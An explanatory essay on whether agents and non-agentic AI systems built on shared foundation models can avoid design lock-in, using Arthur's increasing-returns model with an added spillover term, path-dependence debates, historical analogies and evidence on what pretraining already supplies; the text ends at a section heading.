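# Do shared foundation models keep AI from being locked in to agents?

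## Foundation models, agents and the fear of lock-in

A foundation model is a large neural network that a developer trains once on broad data and then adapts to many uses. The language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are the best-known examples. A developer can adapt such a model to translate, sort documents or estimate how likely a statement is to be true. The same model can become the core of an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing actions and observing their results. A coding agent, for instance, reads a bug report, edits the program, runs the tests, looks at what failed and tries again.

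Agents attract a lot of investment, and some people fear that this will draw in still more until other kinds of systems can no longer compete, whatever their merits. The fear matters most to those who think agents are dangerous. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), for example, warns that the current trajectory towards agents may bring catastrophic risks, and argues for prioritising "tool AI", specialised systems that people use to solve particular problems. One objection is that agents and their alternatives are built on the same foundation models. If so, most of the money spent on agents also improves the alternatives, and switching stays cheap. The strength of this objection depends on how much of what goes into an agent other systems could also use.

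### From untrained network to finished product

An invented example illustrates the stages of building. A company starts with one untrained network and wants to use it to build both a coding agent and a tool that takes a statement and returns only the probability that it is true.

Each stage of training starts from the weights, or parameters (the network's adjustable numbers), that the previous stage produced. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, the network learns to predict the next token, or fragment of text, across a varied collection of documents. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) puts the usual scale at trillions of tokens. Recent production systems use hundreds to thousands of tokens per parameter, although roughly 20 would make the best use of training compute, because the extra training makes the model cheaper to run afterwards.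 The company pretrains the network once. The network can then plausibly continue a half-finished bug report or weather bulletin, but nothing in its training has favoured getting the bug fixed.

Mid-training is a newer and looser term. It reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024, according to *OctoThinker* (2025), and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that it still lacks a standard definition. Working definitions broadly agree that this stage uses less data than pretraining but more than post-training, and that the data is more carefully selected. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as strengthening chosen abilities, such as mathematics, coding and handling long documents, while keeping general competence intact. Both of the company's products could share this stage. But the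 company might also add records of agents at work, and then its supposedly neutral base model would already favour one product. The phrase "the same pretrained model" may therefore refer to networks that were trained rather differently.

Post-training shapes behaviour, and the two products diverge at this stage. Its data sets are often orders of magnitude smaller than those of pretraining, but their size is a poor guide to cost because some post-training generates its own data as it runs. One method, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate worked examples. For a coding agent, each example would have to be a whole episode of work, including every file opened and every command typed. Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pipelines*, judge that writing complete episodes for realistic agent tasks is prohibitively expensive and often infeasible for human annotators.

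Developers therefore use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and a reward signal strengthens whatever led to success. The company would give the model thousands of faulty programs and an isolated computer, let it edit and run them, and reward it when the tests pass, so nobody has to demonstrate the repair. Earlier reinforcement learning for language models mostly trained them to give single answers that people preferred. Sang and colleagues consider this inadequate for agents, whose rewards may come only at the end of a long interaction. Newer algorithms learn from outcomes. For example, group relative policy optimisation compares several attempts at the same task, so the developer doesn't need a second large network to estimate how well each attempt is going.

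For the probability tool, the company could collect statements whose truth it already knows and score each answer by the logarithm of the probability that the tool gave to the truth. Suppose that statements of a certain sort turn out true with frequency $q$ and the tool answers $p$. Its average score is

$$q \log p + (1-q)\log(1-p),$$

which is highest at $p = q$. The tool does best by reporting the frequency as it is. Now let the company count true statements double. The best answer becomes $2q/(1+q)$, and a fifty-fifty statement comes out as two in three. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a paper by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, uses this sort of case to mark the point where preference enters. A classifier trained on plain log likelihood has no goal, in its terms, while one that puts twice the weight on one class does have a preference.

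The remaining part is the scaffold, also called a harness, which is the software around the model that supplies tools, memory, instructions and the loop of repeated calls. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) distinguishes the generative model, which supplies the policy (how to reason and what to propose), from the surrounding architecture, which checks, carries out, limits and records those proposals. The architecture's components include a goal manager, a planner, a tool router, memory, verifiers and a safety monitor. The coding agent needs most of these, while the probability tool needs only input fields for the statement and the context, and a way to display the resulting number.

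Half of this invented case resembles a real proposal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests fine-tuning an existing frontier model into a guardrail that estimates the risk of granting a user's request. However, the paper's longer-term design, the Scientist AI, would be trained from scratch.

### What counts as an agent, and how much

A foundation model in its basic form keeps nothing between calls. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, calls it a stateless inference engine and describes an agent as such a model inside a lasting loop of perceiving, reasoning and acting. These agents persist over time, decide when to act, pursue goals, and work in surroundings that no one has fully modelled in advance. Each of these properties has precedents in ordinary software. For example, a program that keeps a cluster of servers in its intended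 state runs for months and acts unprompted, but a programmer wrote its responses beforehand, whereas an agent built on a foundation model works out what to do after it receives the goal.

A non-agentic system answers, predicts or performs a bounded operation without pursuing goals of its own in the world. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is a clear example, as is the probability tool. Intelligence does not distinguish agentic from non-agentic systems, since a system can predict very well without having goals. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) therefore sets out to measure agency separately from intelligence. Its measures are how rigidly a system keeps its preferences across tasks, how far it proceeds without human oversight, and whether it keeps pursuing a goal when early attempts fail.

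Most real systems fall in between. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy (how much the system can change, and how consequential the setting is), goal complexity and generality. It scores four systems, including two language models that newer ones replaced long ago.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
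|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo scores higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy but lower on every other scale, so the systems can't be ranked in a single order. Claude with tools scores one grade higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on three of the scales, but it has both a better model and added tools, so the scores can't be used to estimate how much the tools alone contributed. However, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that the same foundation model's profile may vary hugely with its environment and the tools built onto it.

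Agency can therefore come from the scaffold, the weights or both. Sang and colleagues define the two extremes. In what they call a pipeline-based agent, hand-written logic directs the model, and the action is $a = f_{\text{pipeline}}(\pi_\theta)$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the model's policy, or way of responding, and $f_{\text{pipeline}}$ is the workflow or prompt wrapped around it. In a model-native agent, training has moved planning, tool use and memory into the weights, so the agent's policy is the model's policy, $\pi_{\text{agent}} \equiv \pi_\theta$. Research assistants that search the web and write reports made this shift. Google's early version used an engineered pipeline to manage its rounds of searching, whereas OpenAI fine-tuned a version of its o3 model to plan the research itself. Even a model-native agent needs some software to execute its commands, so the second formula is an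 idealisation.

A scaffold alone can be enough to produce goal-directed behaviour. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a model trained only on human text is not goal-directed, and developers typically make it so in post-training. But a scaffold that writes a goal into every prompt makes the raw model behave in a goal-directed way too. A user could even do this with the probability tool, by asking which of several actions would most probably achieve a goal, taking that action, reporting what happened and asking again.

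Where a system's agency is located affects lock-in. If it is in a scaffold, removing the scaffold removes the agency, and the underlying model remains just as useful for a rival design. Agency in the weights is harder to remove, and Sang and colleagues think the field is moving in that direction.

### Why early investment might settle the matter

Railway gauges are a common example of how an early choice can outlast its reasons. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a commercial fight over track widths. Jedlička (2026) recounts in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the Union's victory in the Civil War helped make one gauge standard in the United States, which had had more than twenty. Path dependence means that past decisions narrow present ones, and lock-in is the state in which a choice has become hard to reverse. Jedlička notes that lock-in often results less from technical superiority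 than from coordination, sunk costs, organisational routine and sometimes accident.

Many such cases result from increasing returns, where each new user or investor makes an option more attractive to the next. The economist W. Brian Arthur built the standard model of this, and *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) adapts it to the adoption of AI. Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, finds the pattern in software production with AI agents. Models, agent frameworks, development tools, training data, benchmarks and engineers' skills reinforce one another, and organisations that use a certain kind of agent have reason to arrange their work around it. Schieferdecker also draws on Sara Hooker's idea of a hardware lottery, in which research directions prevail partly because they happen to suit the hardware and software of the day. Deep learning, the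 usual example, took off once graphics processors made large networks practical, and its success then drew in better hardware and more software suited to it. It is a more relevant precedent here than railway gauges because it concerns which kind of AI gets developed at all.

Schieferdecker does not compare agents with non-agentic designs, so applying the argument to that comparison is an inference. A reasonable reconstruction is that early money and talent would improve agents, along with the tools, data and benchmarks around them. Better agents would win customers, whose spending would pay for further improvement. Non-agentic designs would have fewer users and researchers and improve more slowly. Eventually, an investor comparing the two would see a mature product beside a prototype and back the mature one, even though equal spending might have made the prototype better. This could happen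 without anyone being foolish or agents being a bad technology.

The claim depends mostly on the phrase "equal spending might have made". If agents would have won anyway, their dominance is ordinary competitive success rather than lock-in. This is hard to test because no equally funded alternative exists for comparison. The claim also has a stronger and a milder version. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, uses lock-in strictly, for a past choice that effectively puts the alternatives out of reach. The fear that non-agentic designs will become permanently uncompetitive requires something close to that. The milder version, in which those designs remain possible but arrive years late and at great expense, is easier to believe and could still matter a good deal if the dangerous period falls within those years.

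### Supplier, model and design

People use "AI lock-in" for at least three different situations, and evidence about one can be of very little use in judging another. A bank that uses coding agents faces supplier lock-in if it wants to leave its AI company but has written its programs for proprietary interfaces and keeps its records in a form that no competitor accepts. It can face model lock-in even if it stays with the same company, because it has fitted its instructions, tests and workflows to the habits of one model and they break when the successor arrives. Schieferdecker's similar categories concern software tied to platforms, infrastructure tied to providers, and software production tied to particular AI models and production environments.

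Design lock-in occurs when a kind of AI system persists because of past investment in it, even though an alternative would now be better if it had received equal development. The fear and the objection conflict only over this third kind of lock-in. Even if the bank could change both its supplier and its model overnight at no cost, every product on offer might still be an agent. An interface that all agents share could even make a supplier easier to leave while giving everyone one more reason to stay with agents. Easy switching between competing agents is therefore weak evidence against design lock-in. There would be stronger evidence for design lock-in if a buyer wanted a non-agentic system for a job that such a system could do, but could not get a good enough one because the development work had gone into agents.

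## The objection premise by premise

No author seems to have set out in full the argument that shared foundation models prevent design lock-in. The version below is a reconstruction.

1. Agents and non-agentic systems share a pretrained model.
2. That model holds most of the investment and most of the capability.
3. What developers add to turn it into an agent is cheap, or is itself reusable.
4. So switching from agents to non-agentic systems is cheap.
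5. So lock-in is weak.

Parts of the objection appear in print. Bengio and colleagues say that developers of non-agentic AI can reuse the existing toolbox, and they assume a shared model in their guardrail proposal. But these claims are about how to build particular designs, and the inference from them to weak lock-in comes from the reconstruction.

Jedlička leans the other way. He expects early choices of architecture, training data and interfaces to shape later systems, and suggests that some of these choices leave "foundational imprints", traces that may pass from a model to its successors. His examples are company policies and national content rules, not agency. But if a tendency to act as an agent can pass down in the same way, non-agentic systems built on a shared model would inherit some of that tendency, which their designers wanted to avoid, along with the model's capabilities.

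### What each step needs

Some agents and non-agentic systems share a pretrained model, as the coding agent and the probability tool in the earlier example do. But AlphaFold doesn't share one with a coding agent, and a Scientist AI trained from scratch wouldn't either. So the objection covers only designs that start from the same kind of model as agents, which may exclude some of the designs that people most want to protect from lock-in.

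The claim about investment and capability combines two claims, since pretraining could account for most of the spending but little of the ability. Suppose a developer spends 80 units on pretraining and 20 on reinforcement learning, and the pretrained model can repair 5 faulty programs in 100 while the finished agent repairs 60. The pretrained model then accounts for four fifths of the spending and, on this crude measure, one twelfth of the ability. A defender of the objection could reply that reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities the pretrained model already had, and that some other kind of post-training would bring them out just as well. That may be right, but the spending figures don't show whether it is.

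The premise that the additions are cheap or reusable fails if any sizeable component is neither. For example, a coding agent might have a cheap scaffold and test environments in which a non-agentic system could also train, but still need a long, expensive course of reinforcement learning that has no use elsewhere. And if turning a model into an agent does cost little, that helps agents as much as their rivals, because anyone can turn an improved non-agentic system into an agent too.

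Low switching costs don't prevent lock-in if users gain too much from choosing what others have chosen. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where cars arrive more or less all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Once enough drivers happen to keep to one side, the rest follow. A driver could change sides without buying anything, but nobody can sensibly do it alone, and Arthur notes that small inducements to individual drivers would probably fail.

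### Reuse share and completion cost

Even a high reuse share doesn't imply that switching is cheap. Suppose developers have spent 100 units on agents and 90 of those units are also useful for a non-agentic system, so the reuse share is 90 per cent. A developer who switches has to pay for whatever the non-agentic system still lacks. The reuse share doesn't measure this completion cost, which could be 60 units. The other 10 units already spent went on things that only agents need, so the developer doesn't have to spend them again.

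In general, let $I$ be the past investment in agents, $\rho$ the reuse share, and $N$ the cost of building a competitive non-agentic system from nothing. The completion cost is

$$C = N - \rho I,$$

as long as the reusable work is all work that the non-agentic system needs. In the example $N$ is 150, so $C = 150 - 90 = 60$. Reuse has saved the developer a lot, since 60 is much less than 150. But with the same reuse share, $N$ could have been 95 and the completion cost only 5, or it could have been 400 and the completion cost 310. For the probability tool, the missing work might include collecting a large stock of statements whose truth is known, training the model to give honest probabilities, and checking those probabilities on questions unlike the ones it trained on.

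The gap can widen over time. Suppose developers spend another 100 units on agents the following year, and 90 are again reusable. This lowers the completion cost only if the new work supplies something the non-agentic system was missing. A better base model might do that, or it might leave all 60 units of specialised work still to do. The 10 units of agent-only work might meanwhile improve the agents, which would raise the standard a competitor has to meet. If matching each unit of agent-only improvement takes one unit of other work, the completion cost rises to 70 after one year and 110 after five, even though the reuse share stays at 90 per cent.

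Developers also need access to work before they can reuse it. The company that owns a base model can fine-tune it for a new purpose, but an outsider who can only rent the finished agent may have to build or buy another base. The reuse share could be close to zero for the outsider even though it is 90 per cent for the owner. This is one reason the objection depends partly on whether companies release model weights or keep them behind a paid interface, a choice Jedlička lists among the decisions that already shape AI's development.

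A completion cost of 60 is small if the finished product would be worth 1,000, but prohibitive if it would be worth 40. The product's value depends partly on how many people already use the alternative.

### Arthur's model of competing technologies

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) shows how that dependence can lead to lock-in. Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Buyers arrive one at a time, when their old equipment wears out, and each must immediately choose A or B and keep it. R buyers naturally prefer A, and S buyers, who are equally common, naturally prefer B. Both types also benefit from a technology's past adoptions, because experience with using it leads to better versions. If $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of earlier adopters of A and B, the payoffs are as follows.

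| | Choosing A | Choosing B |
|---|---|---|
| R buyer | $a_R + r\,n_A$ | $b_R + r\,n_B$ |
| S buyer | $a_S + s\,n_A$ | $b_S + s\,n_B$ |

The constants $a$ and $b$ are what each technology is worth to the buyer before anyone has adopted it, and $r$ and $s$ are the benefit that each earlier adoption adds. An S buyer gives up B when $a_S + s\,n_A > b_S + s\,n_B$, which rearranges to

$$n_A - n_B > \frac{b_S - a_S}{s}.$$

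The right-hand side is the strength of the buyer's preference divided by the benefit per adoption. Beyond that lead, both S and R buyers choose A, so the lead can only grow. R buyers give up A at a matching threshold on the other side.

Outsiders don't know the order in which buyers will arrive, so the lead goes up or down by one, as if on a coin toss, until one technology reaches its threshold. Such a random walk reaches one threshold or the other with probability one. Arthur concludes that one technology must eventually take the whole market, but nobody can tell beforehand which, and it may be the worse one. Once this happens, a small tax or subsidy has no effect, because the gap in payoffs widens with every purchase.

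Suppose that both types of buyer prefer their favourite by 10 and that each adoption adds 1. Lock-in then comes when one technology is 11 adoptions ahead, and each technology has an even chance of winning if buyers are evenly split. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a technical appendix that analyses the model as a Markov chain, gives a formula for uneven splits. If 60 per cent of buyers prefer A, the formula gives A a probability of about 99 per cent of taking the market.

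The result depends on returns continuing to rise. Arthur notes that if the benefits of experience run out and the returns to the two technologies level off, both can share the market. For instance, if agents could never gain more than 8 from being ahead, buyers who prefer something else by 10 would never switch. He also considers a market in which every buyer has a different preference. Buyers then switch gradually as the lead grows, rather than at a single threshold. So a hospital that strongly prefers a non-agentic system might keep choosing one long after most offices had switched to agents.

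### Adding a spillover

The table above assumes that adopting one technology does not benefit the other. The objection is that this assumption is wrong, since an improvement paid for by the users of agents may also improve a non-agentic system built on the same base. Arthur briefly mentions that switching thresholds still appear when the returns to one technology depend on adoptions of its rival. The extension below, which is not his, gives this dependence a simple form to work out how much sharing is needed to prevent lock-in.

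Let $n_A$ now be the number of agentic adoptions and $n_N$ the number of non-agentic ones. Each earlier adoption adds $r$ to the value of its own kind of system and $\theta r$ to the value of the other kind, where $\theta$ is a spillover between 0 and 1. A buyer who prefers the non-agentic option by $d$ compares

$$\text{agentic: } v + r(n_A + \theta n_N), \qquad \text{non-agentic: } v + d + r(n_N + \theta n_A),$$

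where $v$ is a basic value common to both. The buyer gives up the non-agentic option when the agentic payoff is larger. Subtracting one from the other, this happens when $r(1-\theta)(n_A - n_N) > d$, or

$$n_A - n_N > \frac{d}{r(1-\theta)}.$$

With $\theta = 0$ this is Arthur's threshold. With $\theta = 1$ every adoption helps both kinds equally, so the left-hand side of the first inequality is always zero and no lead is long enough to cause lock-in. The table gives the threshold for $d = 10$ and $r = 1$. Its last two columns show how many buyers arrive, on average, before the market locks in to one kind or the other, assuming that buyers who prefer agents also do so by 10 and that indifferent buyers keep to their original preference.

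| Spillover $\theta$ | Lead at which the buyer gives up | Buyers before lock-in, even split | Buyers before lock-in, 60% prefer agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 10 | 121 | 54 |
| 0.5 | above 20 | 441 | 105 |
| 0.9 | above 100 | 10,201 | 505 |
| 1 | never | never | never |

The even-split column uses the standard result that a coin-toss walk takes $k^2$ tosses on average to get $k$ steps from its start, which makes a spillover of 0.9 look very protective. Sharing delays lock-in by much less if the market already leans towards agents, and agents are then almost certain to win. When 60 per cent of buyers prefer agents, for example, the agentic lead grows by about one for every five buyers, so it passes 100 after about 505 of them.

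A high spillover does make lock-in cheaper to undo. With an agentic lead of 150 and no spillover, a buyer who prefers the non-agentic option by 10 would need a subsidy of more than 140 to choose it. With a spillover of 0.9, the agentic advantage from adoption is only 15, so a subsidy of a little over 5 is enough. Incomplete sharing may not prevent lock-in, but it could reduce the subsidy needed to undo it from an unaffordable amount to an ordinary public expense. This seems to be the best point in the objection's favor.

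The completion cost changes these figures and can cancel the protection altogether. Suppose the developer of a non-agentic system has to recover the earlier example's 60 units from its customers, in the same units as their payoffs. With ten customers, each pays 6, which reduces the effective preference from 10 to 4 and the thresholds to 4, 8 and 40. With five customers, each pays 12, which is more than the preference of 10, so these buyers choose agents from the start. They do so even when $\theta = 1$, meaning that everything learned from now on is perfectly shared.

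Spillovers also need not be equal in both directions. A more accurate predictor is a useful component of an agent, so agents might gain the full benefit of every non-agentic adoption, while non-agentic systems gain only half the benefit of every agentic one. The $n_N$ terms then cancel, and a buyer with $d = 10$ gives up the non-agentic option once there have been more than 20 agentic adoptions, regardless of the number of non-agentic ones. Improving non-agentic designs to keep them competitive would, in this case, improve agents at the same rate.

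The spillover $\theta$ measures how much one more adoption benefits the other side, whereas the reuse share concerns money already spent. Some of that benefit is technical and might carry over well. The rest arises among users. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article on economic history, gives the example of a gauge that becomes more valuable to a railway when more connecting railways use it. If a company chooses agents because its suppliers' agents can deal with them directly, a probability tool gains nothing from the connection, even if both run on the same model. The overall $\theta$ would then be an average of a high figure for the model and a low one for the things around it, and nobody has measured either.

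### When lock-in is a mistake that someone could fix

Arthur's argument has had persistent critics. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1995) accept that early choices have lasting effects but doubt that markets often get stuck with an error they could correct. They distinguish three situations that they think other economists treat as one.

In first-degree path dependence, an early choice commits people to a path that is hard to leave but is as good as any other. Liebowitz and Margolis give the trivial example of someone who parts their hair on the left for life because of a whim. A firm that keeps old machinery is another example, if running the old machines costs less than buying and running new ones. In second-degree path dependence, the choice turns out to be worse than some alternative, but nobody could have known so at the time. People may regret it,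 but Liebowitz and Margolis don't call it inefficient, because no available decision would have been better. In third-degree path dependence, people knew of a better, feasible path and still failed to take it. They argue that only this third kind is a market failure, and they call it remediable.

Much of what might look like AI lock-in would not count as a failure by this standard. If a company keeps its coding agent because a non-agentic replacement would cost 60 to complete and save only 40, it is making a sensible decision, even though it would have chosen differently if someone else had paid that cost years earlier. The fear of lock-in is justified only if people fail to develop an alternative that would be worth its full completion cost.

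Liebowitz and Margolis test their distinction on a numerical example of Arthur's. The first adopter of technology A receives 10 and the first adopter of B receives 4. Both payoffs rise with adoption, but B's rises faster, and B is better once there are more than thirty adopters. In Arthur's example, every buyer chooses A. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that this depends on what the buyers know. If they all know the payoffs, and each one's payoff depends on the final number of adopters, they can see that B will be better in a large market and choose it from the beginning. If nobody knows the payoffs, choosing A is unlucky rather than inefficient. A remediable mistake requires somebody who knows that B is better but can't find a way to profit from knowing it. Someone who knew this could, for example, buy the rights to B, sell it cheaply to the first customers and recover the loss from later ones.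 Arthur had claimed the opposite about foresight, that rational expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in worse. Foresight can have either effect, depending on which technology people expect to win.

The remedy of ownership is hard to combine with the objection from shared models. The owner of B recovers the early losses by profiting from B's later success. If everything learned from a non-agentic system also improves its rivals, whoever paid for the early customers has helped competitors who paid nothing. Arthur saw a similar problem with patents. Latecomers can easily get round a narrow patent, while a broad one discourages others from exploring the technology. So the spillover that makes it easier for non-agentic designs to compete also makes it less profitable for any one company to fund them through their early losses.

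Ownership also works only for benefits that customers pay for. A buyer will pay more for a system that gives better answers, but has less reason to pay to reduce a risk that falls mostly on strangers. If agents are dangerous in the way that Bengio and colleagues fear, a market could end up with too many of them even if buyers were perfectly informed and owners were enterprising. Liebowitz and Margolis list missing markets, and affected people who are not yet born, among the reasons others give for expecting such failures. But they would call the outcome remediable only if someone identified a specific arrangement whose benefits exceed its costs.

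A footnote in Liebowitz and Margolis's paper bears directly on design lock-in. In it they describe a further kind of regret, hypothetical path dependence, in which people say that a rejected technology would now be better if it had received the same development. Their example is the electric car, which was less efficient than a petrol car given what was known in 1995. Its supposed advantage depends on what engineers would have learned if they had worked on batteries for a century. Liebowitz and Margolis conclude that such a claim can neither be disproved nor supply any real examples.

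That conclusion seems too strong. The claim can't be proved directly, but later development can provide some evidence. Electric cars became practical rivals to petrol ones after manufacturers had greatly improved lithium-ion batteries, at first mainly for portable electronics. This makes it less plausible that electric cars were absent for so long only because they were permanently inferior, though it doesn't establish that they would have been the right choice in 1900. It also suggests a similar test for AI, which is to give a non-agentic design a substantial budget. The case for design lock-in would be stronger if the design then closed much of the gap with agents, and weaker if it made little progress.

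The economists never settled the wider dispute. Paul David, who made the typewriter keyboard the best-known example of lock-in, replied in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* that the critics had made wrong assumptions about what path dependence implies for policy. In *The Troubled Path of the Lock-In Movement*, Liebowitz and Margolis (2013) look back on their challenge to the evidence for lock-in. By then, lock-in had featured in antitrust cases, most famously against Microsoft.

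### Rivals with a common stock of knowledge

Video recorders closely match the situation the objection describes, because the competing formats shared most of their engineering. Liebowitz and Margolis recount that Sony, Matsushita and JVC had agreed to share technology and patents for an earlier machine. Sony also showed the other two companies the technical details of Betamax before launching it in 1975. When the companies compared machines in April 1976, Sony's representatives thought JVC's VHS was a copy of Betamax. Both used the same kind of tape, the same two-head scanning and the same method of recording. They differed mainly in how the tape threaded through the machine and in the size of the cassette. Sony had made its cassette the size of a paperback, while JVC's was larger and could record for two hours.

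Sony had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, but shared knowledge allowed its rivals to catch up. When the American company RCA asked for a machine that could record a whole football game, Matsushita had a working four-hour model six weeks later. RCA began selling it in the summer of 1977, and VHS was outselling Beta in the United States within months. By 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS. Liebowitz and Margolis show that prices and promotion were closely matched and that buyers wanted the longer playing time, whereas Arthur had attributed the result partly to luck and corporate manoeuvring.

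The case supports the objection on completion cost, since a rival with access to most of the leader's knowledge overcame a two-year lead. But it gives no reason to expect different designs to survive side by side. The two formats could share recording methods, but their cassettes were incompatible, so people who wanted to swap tapes or rent films had a reason to choose whatever others had. In the terms of the extension above, the spillover was high for engineering and close to zero for compatibility, and one format took nearly the whole market. VHS and Beta were also two versions of one product, so winning over buyers of agents with a non-agentic system is harder than winning over Beta buyers with VHS.

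With cars, the rivals had less in common. Steam and petrol cars could use the same roads, wheels and bodies, but improvements to a petrol engine did little to improve a boiler. According to Arthur, petrol gained its decisive edge in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than steam cars. Larger manufacturers such as Ransom Olds then switched to petrol. Arthur cites a 1970 NASA study which found that a steam system could weigh about the same as a conventional one and cost no more in fuel. The study was a design exercise and did not test a car over years of driving, so it shows at most that steam deserved more development than it got.

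The evidence is firmer for a later version of the same contest. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) used car-industry patents from 80 countries to compare "dirty" innovation in combustion engines with "clean" innovation in electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles. Firms with a history of one kind of innovation tended to continue with it, and knowledge spilling over from other inventors reinforced this tendency. It persisted even though clean and dirty cars share a great deal, from brakes to factories. But firms did more clean and less dirty innovation when taxes or markets raised fuel prices. Patents measure invention rather than adoption, so the result applies more directly to the direction of research than to what buyers choose.

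Nuclear reactors also share a large body of basic knowledge, and economists have often cited them as a possible case of lock-in. All power reactors rely on the physics of fission, and most use the heat to make steam for a turbine. Light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the core and slow the neutrons, came to dominate after the United States Navy had developed them for submarines, which gave them a head start when utilities began to buy reactors. Britain and France had built gas-cooled reactors with graphite cores, and Canada used heavy water. All these countries could draw on the same physics, but experience with building, fuelling and licensing one type was much less useful for another.

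In Robin Cowan's model of "technologies of unknown merit", which Liebowitz and Margolis summarise, each trial of a technology improves it and also makes buyers surer of how good it is. This mechanism fits the history above, since a utility might choose light water because others had already run it, without believing that it was the best design. A spillover in performance doesn't reduce that uncertainty. Thousands of companies using coding agents may improve the base model that a probability tool also depends on, but a hospital considering the tool still won't know how well it works in hospitals until one has tried it.

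## How much of an agent is already in the pretrained model

The objection's second premise is that the pretrained model holds most of the investment and most of the capability. The capability claim depends on elicitation, the idea that pretraining gives a model its abilities and post-training mostly gets the model to use them. For example, a pretrained model may be able to fix a bug even if, when given a bug report, it just continues writing the report. If reinforcement learning only makes it fix bugs reliably, the ability is already in the shared model, and a non-agentic system could draw on it too.

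### A thousand examples

The idea became prominent with *LIMA* (2023), in which Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a LLaMA model on only 1,000 prompts and answers. The prompts varied widely, but all the answers had the style of a helpful assistant. *LIMA* proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, while alignment (here, the training that makes it a good assistant) teaches it which formats to use with people. *OpenScholar* (2024) describes a study in which people judged LIMA's answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43 per cent of cases. That is impressive for so little training, but it is weak evidence about agents, because answering a question doesn't require a model to notice that its last action failed and try something else.

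The hypothesis was also vague about what counts as a capability. Critics pointed out that performance on many tasks keeps rising with much more fine-tuning, which seems to contradict it. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, give it an exact form. They measure how complex a task $T$ is by asking how short a program $P$ can be and still score at least $\delta$ on it. If the program can also use a model's weights $\theta$, the complexity becomes

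$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}.$$

The hypothesis is that many tasks need a very long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it. The program can contain compressed training examples, some extra weights or just a prompt, so all three ways of adapting a model can be compared by program length.

Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program that adapts a model to a task, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured the shortest ones they could find. Programs of about 151 kilobytes were enough to make open models perform well on some of their tasks, which covered maths, translation and following instructions. However, the programs that got the best performance out of purely pretrained models were typically megabytes or gigabytes long. After post-training, far shorter programs achieved the same performance.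 This suggests that pretraining had already made that performance possible, and post-training made it much easier to obtain.

### What a model can do in 256 attempts

Researchers can also look for hidden abilities by letting a model try many times. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, it solves it at least once with probability $1-(1-p)^k$.

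Suppose a test has two problems. The pretrained model solves one in 5 per cent of attempts and the other in 2 per cent. After reinforcement learning, the model solves the easier problem in 90 per cent of attempts and never solves the harder one. On pass@1, the pretrained model scores 3.5 per cent and the trained model 45 per cent. On pass@256, the pretrained model scores nearly 100 per cent, while the trained model scores only 50 per cent.

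Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found something like this in real models. They tested models on maths, coding and visual reasoning problems before and after reinforcement learning in which a program checks each answer. The table gives their results for one 7-billion-parameter model on 821 difficult maths problems that it hadn't trained on.

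| Steps of reinforcement learning | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Training nearly tripled the model's success rate on a single attempt, but with 256 attempts per problem, the trained model solved slightly fewer problems than the pretrained one. On a set of 30 competition problems, a trained model solved 19, and the pretrained model solved all of those and four more. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the pretrained model's results. Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on the 25 hardest grade-school problems it had solved and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

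The evidence that reinforcement learning narrows a model's range is weaker than the evidence that it fails to widen it. Three other training algorithms left pass@256 on the same 821 problems slightly above the pretrained model's. Yue and colleagues also found that post-training can add abilities if it brings in outside information. Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning, raised the small model's scores at every number of attempts.

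*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 grade-school problems that a small maths model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards, judged by its single most likely answer. Given 64 attempts at each, the original model solved all 29. Much of the apparent gain from short training in this study came from putting answers in the required format.

### Steering a pretrained model

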